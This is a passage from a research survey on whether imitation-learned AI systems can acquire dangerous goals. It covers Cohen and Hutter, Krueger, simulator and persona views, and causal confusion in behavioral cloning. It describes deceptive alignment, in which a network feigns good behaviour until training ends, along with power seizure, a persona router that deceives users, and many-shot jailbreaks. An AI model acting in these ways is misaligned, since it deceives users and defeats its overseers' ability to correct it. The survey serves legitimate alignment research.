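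This version is more extreme than Krueger's own example, where the student gets nearly everything right and misses one limit. Cohen and Hutter address mistakes of that size. They expect an advanced learning algorithm to make any small edit to the student's explanation that would make it fit the data better. This argument is persuasive when the limit shows up regularly in the records, as human reluctance to seize power surely does in some form, but it doesn't cover a limit that has never yet affected the teacher's behavior.

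A defender of Krueger could also say that networks learn in stages, and that a network may learn general planning before it learns the restrictions on how people plan. It would then briefly plan without those restrictions. But under ordinary cloning the network does not act until training ends, so this stage is a problem only if training stops too early or if the restrictions reduce the loss too little for the network to learn them.

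### Plans that nobody carries out

Cohen and Hutter also consider an argument from a 2023 post by Yudkowsky. According to this argument, an imitator that can simulate people reasoning from ends to means must contain a subroutine that can reason that way, and this subroutine will discover that gaining control over humans is the easiest way to achieve its ends.

Their first reply is that imitating people requires only the human kind of planning, which is fairly good and a bit lazy, and not a planner that uses every available resource. Their second reply is that a planning subroutine would not carry out its own plans. Such a subroutine needs a goal, a list of available actions, and a model of what those actions do. If the goal is to manufacture computers and the available actions are keystrokes that can send emails and access a bank account, the subroutine returns a list of keystrokes. No computers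 get made unless something then sends the emails. The plan would carry itself out only if the available actions were to write particular values into the memory of the machine running the subroutine, and imitating a person never involves giving the subroutine those actions.

The second reply works well against the worry that a subroutine will hijack the student for its own purpose. But a cloned agent's output is a prediction of the teacher's next action, and engineers connect that output to the keyboard or the steering wheel. If the student accurately simulates the teacher's planning, it therefore carries out a plan that serves the teacher's goal. In that case only the first reply is reassuring, and it depends on the teacher being human.

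Cohen and Hutter apply a related idea to the worry that a student wanting accurate predictions might take over the world's computers to predict better. They trace this worry to a 2008 post by Yudkowsky. They reply that the choices made by the student's prediction-seeking part have only ever affected the computation around them. A model of that small environment is much simpler than a model in which those choices also change the planet, so the part has no reason to believe that it could take over anything.

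### A student that behaves well until training ends

Hubinger and colleagues' most alarming scenario is deceptive alignment, in which a network with an unrelated objective behaves as its trainers want so that training won't change that objective. They give three conditions for it. The network's objective must extend beyond the next update to its weights. The network must be able to model that training selects for some base objective, and have an idea of what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

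A small grid example illustrates this. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B as often as possible. It plays five episodes, and training can modify it only after the first and second. If it goes to B in the first episode, training makes it seek A instead, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it can go to B in the remaining three. The agent knows all of this.

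Cohen and Hutter object that this example, like the others in the paper, is not about imitation. To apply the idea to cloning, they imagine a network that contains a "subagent" with its own goals. During training, the subagent consults another part of the network that computes what a human would do, and approves the answer. They give two reasons for doubting that such a network would arise or last.

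One reply is that the subagent could arise only because it is useful for predicting human actions, and for that job it can treat the world as ending when the current computation ends. It doesn't need to regard itself as something that runs on a machine, persists through weight updates and will later be deployed. A student trained on stock prices or chess moves may well have no such beliefs. The reply seems weaker for a student trained on large amounts of text, because the text may describe how developers train and deploy networks. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a system could learn about its situation from its inputs, as a stock forecaster might if it received data on current AI technology. Having the information still wouldn't give the subagent a goal that extends beyond training.

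The other reason is that the subagent couldn't protect itself. Its only useful act during training is to approve the human imitation, and, as Cohen and Hutter put it, "a rock could do that". A part of the network that always approves wastes weights, so training would tend to replace it with a constant, or reuse the weights to catch exceptions and improve the prediction. The subagent can choose only whether to approve, so it can't steer the changes to thousands or millions of weights.

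The strength of this pressure depends on how much the student has left to learn. For a typical network, the error signal at the output is the difference between 1 and the probability the student assigned to the teacher's action. If that probability is 0.999, the signal is a thousandth of what it would be at zero, so a student that already matches a predictable teacher changes slowly and might keep useless parts for a long time. Cohen and Hutter say they have no conclusive argument, because the details depend on the network's architecture. If the subagent and the imitating part share weights, training can't simply remove one of them. They still expect the subagent to decay, much as a network that once recognized both pictures and music would lose its ability to recognize music if training continued on pictures alone.

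### Human until something new happens

Michael Cohen also co-authored a theorem that is in some tension with the reply to Krueger. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the teacher's behavior. Each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's initial weight.

For any program ν that fits the data, there is a second program, ν′, that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts the actions of a near-perfect optimizer for some utility function. The second program needs extra code to describe the event and the utility function, plus one number and a small fixed amount of code for the search. If these additions come to Δ bits, ν′ has at least 2^−Δ times the prior weight of ν. Data can't change that ratio until the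 event occurs, because the two programs make the same predictions until then.

So an explanation in which the teacher acts like a human most of the time and like an optimizer in one special case is cumbersome, as Cohen and Hutter say, but an ideal imitator can't discard it. If Δ is 50, ν′ has about 10⁻¹⁵ of the weight of ν, and an imitator that simply samples its actions will almost never follow ν′. The danger comes when developers train the imitator further by reinforcement learning and rely on a penalty for straying from its original behavior. The penalty measures how improbable the new behavior was for the original imitator. A policy that switches to optimizing after the event incurs a penalty of about Δ bits only once, and can then go on optimizing indefinitely. Collecting more human data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

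The team tested part of this with Mixtral, an openly available language model, as the imitator. An agent built on Mixtral played a schoolteacher, the unmodified model played the pupil, and the agent earned more reward the more positive the pupil's replies were. The team limited how far the agent could diverge from Mixtral over a whole conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to stay silent. The pupil then stayed silent too, which counted as neutral and earned the agent half the maximum reward. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent still used almost all of the allowed divergence to move toward silence.

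Ten nats correspond to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues find it implausible that even that share of the training conversations had a teacher who repeatedly responded to a pupil with silence. They conclude that the imitator gives simple behaviors too much probability, even when people hardly ever behave that way. They also acknowledge that the simplicity of silence doesn't come from its being optimal, so the experiment does not confirm the theory's claim that near-optimal behavior has a short description.

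### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator meant to avoid errors of this kind. It keeps a list of the currently most probable explanations of the teacher, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any explanation on the list gives it. When the explanations disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator lets the teacher decide with the remaining probability. For example, if the list has two explanations, one giving "left" 90% and "right" 10% and the other giving them 70% and 30%, the imitator goes left with probability 70%, goes right with probability 10%, and asks for help with probability 20%.

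If the teacher's true policy is on the list, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the teacher would, so it never does on its own initiative what the teacher would never do, even in a completely new situation. The true policy stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the weight the imitator gave the true policy at the start and α sets how improbable a policy must become before the imitator drops it. A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious.

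An imitator could get the same safety by always asking, so the authors also had to show that the questions become rare. Write q_t for the probability of asking at step t, and |A| for the number of available actions. They proved that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} q_t^3\right] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

Because the sum is finite, the questions must become less frequent over time, though they may never stop. Another theorem covers events, such as a crash or a lost customer, over a fixed number of steps. An event that would be extremely unlikely with the teacher in charge is still unlikely with the imitator in charge, although the guarantee is considerably weaker for the imitator.

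In a simulated travel agency, the imitator had to learn the restaurant preferences of three fussy clients, starting from about half a million possible policies. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps (most of which required no recommendation), and no client quit. The theorem guarantees far less. If all the policies start equally likely, the limit on the sum of cubes in this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768 anyway.

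The method has other drawbacks. The teacher has to remain available indefinitely, and setting α requires a guess at w. One of the imitator's explanations must also match the teacher exactly, which Cohen, Bengio and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings. They recommend the general version as a safer starting point for reinforcement learning, but they could not test it because nobody knows how to run it efficiently enough to be practical.

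### What good imitation assumes

Cohen and Hutter's basic argument relies on the claim that an advanced imitator will imitate well. If "advanced" means that the system fits its records extremely well, the claim is true in familiar situations but may not hold in unfamiliar ones, where students with identical loss can behave differently. If it means that the system also does what a human would do in unfamiliar situations, the argument assumes what Krueger doubts.

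The situations that matter most for extinction are unfamiliar. An imitator might run as thousands of copies, think far faster than any person, or control equipment that no individual has ever controlled. No human has ever been able to rule all of humanity, so history doesn't show who would refuse total control if they could take it, and plenty of people have sought as much power as they could reach. Even a perfect imitator would have to extrapolate what a person would do with a real chance of total control from people who never had one.

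One can reply that people usually gain power gradually, and that most lose interest in more wealth or influence well before they control everything, so a faithful imitator would do the same. That is a reasonable guess about most people, but an imitator trained on many people has also learned from the ambitious ones. Cohen and Hutter's other premise, that very few people in total control would accept human extinction, seems much more likely to hold, because extinction would kill the ruler's own family and friends. It does not, however, rule out a tyranny that keeps everyone alive.

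### When the teacher is an optimizer

The premises about human history and human values don't apply to a student that copies a program trained to maximize reward. Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to imitators of people, and they consider sufficiently capable agents that plan over the long term to be a serious extinction risk. If such an agent would seize control in some situation, a student that copied it perfectly would do the same.

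Their answer to Krueger mostly reverses when the teacher is goal-directed. "This teacher chooses the best action for goal X" may be both the simplest explanation of the whole dataset and close to the truth. The reassurance that humans plan a bit lazily no longer applies, and the student's output still controls whatever the teacher controlled. What the student could do with that control depends on the teacher's environment. A clone of a chess program can only choose chess moves, however single-mindedly its teacher pursued checkmate.

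The reply to deceptive alignment holds up better because it is about what training does to a useless part of the network, which hardly depends on who produced the data. The theorem about the imitator that asks for help also holds for any teacher the imitator can represent. But it guarantees only that the student will rarely do what the teacher would almost never do, which is little reassurance if the teacher is dangerous.

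Krueger's concern also applies to teachers that aren't human. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* describes the human as just one example of a process that we can model as planning over a long horizon. A reward-trained teacher may have limits too, such as optimizing only for the current game or giving little weight to distant rewards, and a student could fail to learn them in the same way. The student could also make the opposite error and learn the teacher's usual moves without its planning, which would make it less capable than the teacher and quite possibly less dangerous.

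## The view that the student only simulates its teacher

The views so far treat any goal found in the student as the student's own, whether it was copied well or badly. On another view, a model trained to predict is a simulator that can generate the behavior of agents with many different goals, and those goals belong to the simulated agents.

The pseudonymous writer janus set out this view in the 2022 essay "Simulators", which was mainly about language models like GPT-3 that had been trained only to predict text. Given a text, such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program generates writing by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. janus compares the model to the laws of physics and the text to a situation that develops under them. The same laws govern a person who passes an exam and a person who fails it,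 so failing the exam isn't a failure of physics. In the same way, janus argues, a character in a generated story, which the essay calls a simulacrum, can want revenge even though the network doesn't.

According to janus's prediction orthogonality thesis, a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability. For example, the same network can write both sides of an argument and have either side lose. Improving the predictor doesn't necessarily make the simulated agents more skilled, since it may only reproduce a weak player's mistakes more accurately.

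janus also rejects the view that the network is an agent whose one goal is to predict well. Such an agent would have reasons to make text easier to predict, to improve itself and to avoid being shut down. But the model generates no text during training, which scores each prediction against a token already fixed in the data, so steering toward easier text has never lowered the loss. janus contrasts this with a generative adversarial network that drew anime characters and always posed them with their hands hidden, because hands are hard to draw. That network could avoid hands because it produced the pictures that were judged, whereas a cloned student doesn't affect which situations appear in its teacher's records.

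This argument is against one goal, accurate prediction over the long run. janus assumes that training has produced a network that aims at prediction, and leaves open whether training will do so.

### Two teachers and one student

An invented example shows how one predictor can have opposed goals in different contexts. Two teachers repeatedly pick a red or a blue marble. One prefers red, the other prefers blue, and each picks its preferred color 90% of the time. The student trains on an equal number of sequences from each teacher, without names, and learns to predict the next pick from the earlier picks in the same sequence.

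Before the first pick, the best prediction is 50% red. Suppose the first two picks are red. The probability that they came from the red-seeker is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^2}{0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{0.81}{0.82} \approx 98.8\%$$

and the student should predict red next with probability 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or about 89%. If the student now makes the picks itself, by sampling from its predictions, it behaves almost exactly like someone who likes red.

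Each red pick multiplies the odds in favor of the red-seeker by 9, and each blue pick divides them by 9. Two blue picks therefore bring the student back to even odds. After two more blue picks, it assigns 98.8% probability to the blue-seeker and picks red only 11% of the time, with no change to its weights. If the records had included names, a name at the start of the sequence would have switched the goal at once.

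This kind of inference gives a lower loss than a compromise between the goals. A student that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69 per pick, while one that works out whose sequence it is reading gets close to 0.33 on long sequences. When the student starts with no previous picks, its first pick is 50/50, its second matches the first 82% of the time, and by the tenth it has nearly always settled into one of the two characters.

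The student can do this without a model of either teacher. It can keep a running count *d* of reds minus blues and predict red with probability (0.9 × 9^d + 0.1)/(9^d + 1), which gives the same 89% when *d* is 2. So a student can switch between goals, in the predictive sense, without representing a goal or comparing options.

### Predicting people and imitating them

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives a related account, in which a powerful language model may be best understood as a model of the world together with a "camera", their term for the procedure that collected the training data. A prompt acts as an observation through that camera, and the model infers what sort of world would have produced it. For example, if a text reports that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about Hubinger may infer a return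 home to family, while a model with the information that Hubinger grew up there may infer an earthquake.

They doubt that a capable model could simulate just one author at a time, because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings. The model would have to represent at least the author's immediate environment, including other agents with their own goals.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish this kind of prediction from imitation learning. They see no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it was trained to imitate. A predictor might, because a prompt can describe circumstances in which more capable people would exist, and the model can predict what those people would write. Even then, it could not do more than some conceivable human could.

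An imitator and a predictor can have the same loss on the same records but generalize differently. Suppose someone tells the marble student that the next sequence comes from a person who likes red even more than the first teacher did. An imitator that has learned two patterns of behavior would pick red at most 90% of the time, while a predictor that has learned what liking red involves might go up to 97%. janus makes a similar point, describing GPT as behavioral cloning of a whole world of text instead of a single demonstrator.

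That flexibility also worries Hubinger and colleagues. If the most likely author of some text is a dangerous AI, an accurate predictor will write what that AI would write. They therefore recommend prompts that lead the model to predict humans.

They are more optimistic about deceptive alignment because they think "predict the next observation" is a very short instruction for a network that already models the world, so a deceptive network with a different goal would not be much simpler. But the network also needs a rule for what counts as its camera in unfamiliar conditions, and they worry that a drive for power might be a simpler way to determine this.

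### Where the agency might sit

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the simulator view to the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Its authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They propose that training on text teaches a network a wide range of characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They suggest predicting what the resulting model will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

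*The persona selection model* describes the later training as an update on evidence, like the one in the marble example. Each training example raises the probability of the personas that would have responded that way and lowers the probability of the others. The paper uses the same reasoning to explain why training on insecure code can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations.

Suppose further training has the same effect on the marble student as seeing two red picks in advance. The student then starts every new sequence 98.8% sure of the red-seeker, but a user can still turn it into a blue-seeker by showing it four blue picks. In some similar attacks on language models, the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of the Assistant agreeing to harmful requests, and the model continues to agree.

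Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant explains everything, and they describe a range of views about where any further agency might be.

On the operating system view, the network itself is neutral, and every goal belongs to one of the characters it simulates. Later training may add something simple, such as a filter that blocks certain content, but no new goals.

On the router view, training also builds a mechanism that chooses which character to simulate. Even a crude mechanism could serve a goal that no character has. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a lying Alice or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know what happened, so by switching to him the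 system would deceive its users even though no character lies. A lie detector built to recognize dishonest characters might miss this.

On the actor view, another humanlike character is playing the Assistant. If this actor plays the part faithfully, understanding the Assistant is still enough to predict the model's behavior. But an unfaithful actor may change the performance to serve its own goals, as someone playing Hamlet might add a plea for higher pay for actors.

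The masked shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster, is at the far end of the range. On this view, the network itself has alien goals and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. It might stop playing the Assistant in a sufficiently unfamiliar situation. Of these views, this is the closest to deceptive alignment.

### Why the persona model may be incomplete

Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect that the Assistant accounts for most of the agency. Many developers believe that later training mostly brings out abilities the network already has. Reusing a character is also a simpler way to fit the training examples than building a new agent, and networks probably favor reuse.

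However, networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone. They had no characters to reuse, so their agency must have come from somewhere else. The same thing could happen in language models, and it has more opportunity to happen as companies do more training after the text-prediction stage. Marks and colleagues did not find that their model became worse at predicting behavior during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they consider it plausible that it will.

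Their experiments give mixed evidence. Outside a conversation, trained assistants mostly still behave like plain text predictors. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it treated the request as part of a programming file and continued the file. An alien agent with stable goals would presumably have shown more sign of them.

The coin-flip experiment is harder to reconcile with the view that the model is a pure predictor. In the prompt, a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin will decide between a harmless probability problem and a program for poisoning a city's water. The text breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It wrote "heads", the harmless outcome, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference persisted across 50 versions of the prompt, half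 with heads and tails swapped. Before its assistant training, the same network typically gave each outcome about 50%.

The best prediction for a fair coin is 50%, which has an expected loss of 0.69. The model's expected loss is about 2.25 after its two probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. So the strictest operating system view, that the trained assistant is still purely a predictor of ordinary text, seems wrong at least in this case. The result is compatible with looser versions of that view, in which the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network generates, or the network has learned to write stories in which events go the Assistant's way. It is also compatible with the shoggoth view, in which the network itself has acquired the preference.

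In *Clement Dumas's Shortform*, Clément Dumas suggests another reading, in which the character has gained some influence over the simulator. Dumas compares this to reports of generated stories in which a character finds a magic book and announces that whatever is written in it will come true. What the character writes in the book then shapes the story because it has become part of the text the model is continuing.

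Other work suggests that the Assistant is more than just one role among many. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examined a trained model's internal features and found that role-play characters keep a core of features associated with the Assistant. That fits a version of the actor view in which the Assistant is the actor. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), trained assistants can recognize when they are generating text themselves, while models trained only on text prediction can't. The paper also reports that the assistants are recognizing the Assistant character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers the argument that simulated characters are too fleeting and too numerous to count as individuals. This argument is weaker for a character that training has made the default.

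### When there is only one teacher

If the marble records no longer include the blue-seeker, the best prediction is 90% red whatever came before. A student trained on these records still picks red 90% of the time after two blue picks, while the earlier student would have dropped to 11%. Connected to a robot arm, the new student would collect red marbles as reliably as its teacher did. It is less clear what calling this student only a simulator would mean.

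The claim that the student only simulates its teacher could mean that the network would generate other agents in other contexts. If the network started from random weights and saw only this teacher, training gave it no other agents to generate. If it was a general language model before it was cloned on this teacher, it may still be able to generate others. This matters in practice because an unusual situation might lead it to generate one of them instead of the teacher.

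The view could also mean that the network has no goal, such as accurate prediction, beyond its teacher's. An experimenter could in principle test this by checking whether the student gives up red marbles to make later picks easier to predict. janus's argument still applies, because training scores the student against fixed records, regardless of how many teachers wrote them.

The phrase could also mean that the goal is really the teacher's and the student only displays it. This makes no difference to someone who cares about the supply of red marbles. janus similarly concedes that a language model's outputs can have effects even if the model doesn't care about those effects.

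A single teacher can also have more than one goal. A chess search program that plays against itself looks for a win for White on one move and a win for Black on the next. A network cloned from its games plays both opponents with one set of weights, as janus describes. But the search program also switches sides, and few people would conclude from this that it isn't pursuing wins. The ability to switch sides is therefore poor evidence that a student only simulates its teacher.

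janus lists as an open question whether a simulator would end up like a reward-trained agent if a reward-maximizing agent had produced every training example. Hubinger and colleagues describe one way this could happen. They are discussing a predictor that developers train further, with rewards, until every task calls for the same helpful agent. Such a network no longer has to predict anything else, so training might strip away the rest of the predictor and keep only the agent's process of optimization. To prevent this, they suggest mixing in some of the original training data or penalizing drift from the original model.

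A student trained from the start to imitate only one teacher has no wider prediction task to keep the simulator distinct from the agent it simulates. If the teacher is a planner and the student learns to plan, the simulator and the simulated agent may be the same computation. The student may also copy the teacher's behavior without simulating a planner or becoming one, as the flight rules did when they landed a plane without representing a goal.

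Hubinger and colleagues expect that if a language model is cloned on one teacher after pretraining, ordinary supervised training will leave the predictor mostly intact, because it resembles pretraining. They make exceptions for data generated by the model itself and data selected for high reward. A dataset made up entirely of a reward-maximizer's actions seems close to the second exception.

Some evidence suggests that supervised training can do more than choose a character. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that training on text the model had not written was enough to give it some ability to recognize its own output. The paper's tentative explanation is that training makes the model more confident about text in the Assistant's format, so its own writing contains fewer surprises.

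### Whether the loss rewards simulation

Critics of janus's essay object that nothing in the loss favors simulation. They use "simulate" to mean working out how a system changes from one moment to the next and then running it forward. A perfect simulation of the world would predict text very well, but so would any other method that gets the tokens right. Yudkowsky gives the example of a web page that lists hashes, each followed by its plaintext. Simulating the author would not help a model predict the plaintexts, because the author never had to crack the hashes.

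Defenders reply that "simulator" refers to the loop that generates the text. In that loop, the text is the state of a small world, and the network provides the rule for updating it, by whatever method it computes that rule. One defender compares this with weather forecasting. Traditional models divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate the physics in each, while GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, forecasts from patterns in past weather without those calculations. A language model would be a simulator in the same sense as GraphCast.

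This answers the objection but leaves a much weaker claim. Any policy that acts repeatedly, including the table of moves from the coin example, is a rule that takes one state to the next. We therefore can't infer from a student being a simulator in this sense whether it plans or what it will do when the coin moves. The claim is now only a warning against attributing a goal to a network just because it showed that goal in one context, which is most useful when the records come from many teachers.

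Some critics think the short-sightedness of the loss explains more than simulation does, because the loss scores one token at a time. But in a transformer, later positions can read the results of earlier ones, so training also shapes the earlier computations to help with later predictions. Training still doesn't reward the model for choosing a token that makes later ones easier to predict, because the data has already fixed which token comes next.

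### Predictors that change what they predict

Another objection comes from active inference, a theory that brains can reduce their prediction errors by improving their model of the world or by acting to make the world fit the model. Someone who expects to be holding a cup can revise the expectation or pick up the cup. Proponents of the objection argue that a language model resembles a brain whose actions and perceptions are poorly connected. People publish its outputs, which enter the next model's training set, so the next model learns from a world that the previous one has altered.

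Suppose a model finds an unusually clear way to explain a formula. Readers repeat it in papers and blog posts. When developers train the next model, the computation that produced the explanation predicts the new text well, so training strengthens it. Proponents don't claim the model wants this. They expect the effect to grow as models learn more continuously and get more access to the web, and they think such models will also come to represent themselves as a cause of what they observe.

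Suppose a teacher picks red marbles 60% of the time and a student predicts 62%. If the student makes half the picks in the next set of records, 61% of those picks are red. A new student that also predicts 62% is now off by one point instead of two. If the first student makes all the picks, the records are 62% red and the same prediction matches them exactly.

In ordinary behavioral cloning, the teacher finishes the records before the student acts, so nothing the student does later can change its loss. The objection is therefore no reason to expect a cloned robot or chess network to steer toward predictable situations, although it may steer toward whatever its teacher wanted. The objection becomes relevant when developers retrain the student on logs of its own behavior. Even then, the process favors errors that happen to spread, which doesn't mean the student plans to spread them.

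Forecasts can also cause what they predict. If depositors trust a model that predicts a bank run, they may withdraw their money and cause the run. A forecast of calm would also have come true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which forecast the model gives. Hubinger and colleagues warn that training a model on its own outputs makes such self-fulfilling predictions more likely.

Hubinger and colleagues also consider a predictor that does plan. A capable predictor has to select which parts of the world to model in detail, so they expect it to optimize its own computation to some extent. It might then treat the rest of the world as another resource for making predictions. Cohen and Hutter's reply applies here too: a predictor has no reason to model its choices as affecting the rest of the world. Hubinger and colleagues hope that networks will naturally learn a boundary between themselves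 and the world, but they think it would be very hard to tell from behavior alone whether a network had learned one.

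## The view that the student copies correlations instead of reasons

A student that plans, or that simulates a planner, has learned something about how its teacher decides, but a student can also predict its teacher's actions from things that merely accompany them. The standard example is in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), where two hypothetical networks clone the same driver. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, where a lamp comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard covered.

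Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive. The first has learned to brake when the lamp is lit, and on the road the lamp lights only after the car has braked. This mistake, treating an effect of the driver's action as its cause, is called causal confusion.

### Why a better predictor can be a worse driver

An example with invented numbers shows how the loss can be lower for the worse driver. Suppose a driver always obeys a traffic light that changes on average once every 100 video frames. A network that sees only the road misreads the light in 3% of frames, so it predicts 97% of the driver's actions, with a loss of about 0.135.

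Now uncover the lamp, which shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. Suppose the lamp is lit and the network reads the light as green. Either the driver is still braking and the network has misread the light, or the light has just changed. The odds that the driver is still braking are

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.03}{0.01 \times 0.97} \approx 3.1$$

so the best prediction is a 75% chance of braking. The same calculation applies when the lamp is off and the light looks red, with a 75% chance that the driver keeps going. The network's top choice is now always whatever the driver did last. It is right 99% of the time, and its loss falls to about 0.025.

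When this network drives, the lamp shows the network's own last action. If the network always takes the action it rates most likely, a car that starts out braking never moves, and a moving car never stops for a red light. If it samples from its predictions instead, it pulls away after about four green frames. Copying the lamp predicts the driver's action better than reading the traffic light whenever the network misreads the light more often than the driver changes action. A higher frame rate makes this more likely, because the driver changes action in a smaller share of frames.

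De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks, Mountain Car and a one-legged hopping robot, and on the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The teachers were trained by reinforcement learning. In each task, one student saw the usual observations and another also saw the teacher's previous action, either as an extra number or as a small digit on the screen. Both students had the same architecture, learned from the same demonstrations and reached nearly zero error on held-out demonstrations.

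With more demonstrations, the ordinary students approached the teacher's reward. The students with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never caught up. In Pong, the student that saw the digit predicted the teacher's actions better than the ordinary student did, but scored lower when it played.

A later study, *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), cloned human players on 15 Atari games, with and without the digit. The digit cut the clone's average score from 734 to 263 in Demon Attack and from 8,646 to 3,597 in Q\*bert, but hardly mattered in Freeway (22.4 against 22.1).

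### Finding out which inputs the teacher used

Ranking the inputs by how well they predict the teacher's next action would not identify the ones the teacher used. In Mountain Car, the previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the next action, which was more than one of the two inputs the teacher used (0.38 bits) and slightly less than the other (0.71 bits). A standard statistical search for causes also failed, because none of the three inputs added more than 0.03 bits once the previous state and action were known. De Haan and colleagues therefore used interventions.

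If there are *n* inputs, the teacher might have used any of 2ⁿ sets of them. The researchers summarized each frame of Pong with 30 numbers, which gives about a billion possible sets. Instead of training a student for each set, they trained one network with random masks. Each mask sets some inputs to zero, and the network also receives the mask, so it learns to predict the teacher's actions from any subset of the inputs.

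They then chose a mask in one of two ways:

- **By acting.** The network plays an episode with one mask, and a regression estimates how much each input adds to the total reward. Later episodes favor the masks with higher estimates.
- **By asking.** The method finds situations where the masked policies disagree most, asks the teacher what it would do there, and keeps the mask that best fits the answers. A driver who accelerates on a clear road with the lamp lit would soon rule out the lamp.

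Letting the student act worked better than asking the teacher. On Mountain Car and the hopping robot, acting recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes and identified the correct inputs. In Pong and UpNDown, the student that acted did as well as one that had never seen the digit. Asking the teacher helped on the two control tasks but not on the Atari games.

The method also needs each input to represent one thing. When the researchers scrambled Mountain Car's three inputs together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with acting and from −140 to −165 with asking. Choosing a mask by reward adds a signal that behavioral cloning doesn't have, so a student repaired this way provides little evidence about what copying produces by itself.

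### Copycats and cars that won't start

Few students can see a brake lamp, but many receive past observations, which can also reveal the teacher's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a car that waits at a red light and then drives off. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts every step correctly except the one when the light turns green, but on the road it would never drive off. They call this the copycat problem.

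Researchers compared how predictable the teachers' and students' actions were in six simulated robots. The students saw the robot's joint positions in the two latest frames, but not the joint speeds. For each robot, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone. For the humanoid robot, the prediction error was 0.69 on the teacher's actions and 0.018 on the student's. The student was more predictable than the teacher in all six cases, and the students with the largest difference tended to earn the smallest share of their teacher's reward. Some students trained to copy a running robot never started to move.

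Hiding past frames from the student is not a good general solution, because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. On the running robot, students that saw one frame scored −38 on average and those that saw two scored 820. The teacher scored 1,336.

Wen and colleagues trained a second network to guess the teacher's previous action from the student's internal features, and trained the student to make those guesses fail. The second network also received the current action, so training did not push the student to discard information about the past that the current action already contained. On the hopping robot, this made the student's prediction error about ten times larger but raised its reward from 293 to 683. A fuller version of the method reached 1,086, compared with the teacher's 1,780.

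Speed can mislead a student in a similar way. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) cloned a driving program in a simulated town. The program had access to the exact position of every car and pedestrian and planned its route with a standard search algorithm. The student received a camera image, its own speed and directions such as "take the next right", so it had to learn how to drive but not how to plan a route.

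In the recorded driving, a stationary car nearly always stays still in the next frame. The student learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and it sometimes stopped and failed to start again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. The share of test drives that failed this way rose with the amount of training data, and in most scenarios the best students were trained on 10 hours of driving rather than 50 or 100.

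Training the network to also predict its speed from the image made it rely less on the speed input, though some cars still got stuck. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, the added task raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets but only from 54% to 56% in ordinary traffic.

### Misread causes or feedback?

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) accepts that such students fail but disputes the explanation. It argues that the previous action was not a true confounder in the 2019 experiments because the student could see it. If the student sees everything that affects the teacher's choice, the records show how the teacher responds to each situation. With unlimited data on every combination of inputs, and a model flexible enough to represent the teacher, plain cloning would recover the teacher's policy.

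They attribute the failures to limited data or a limited model, and say that feedback makes them worse. A car that brakes by mistake turns on its own brake light, which makes it brake again. This is a form of covariate shift, in which a model's inputs in use are distributed differently from those in training.

In the standard worst-case bound, a student that errs on a fraction ε of the teacher's situations may make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one mistake can lead to others. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes never led to others. Spencer and colleagues consider a middle case, in which the student reaches no situation more than C times as often as the teacher does. If any single mistake adds at most 1 to the total when the teacher takes over afterward, the bound is TCε, or one mistake when C = 10.

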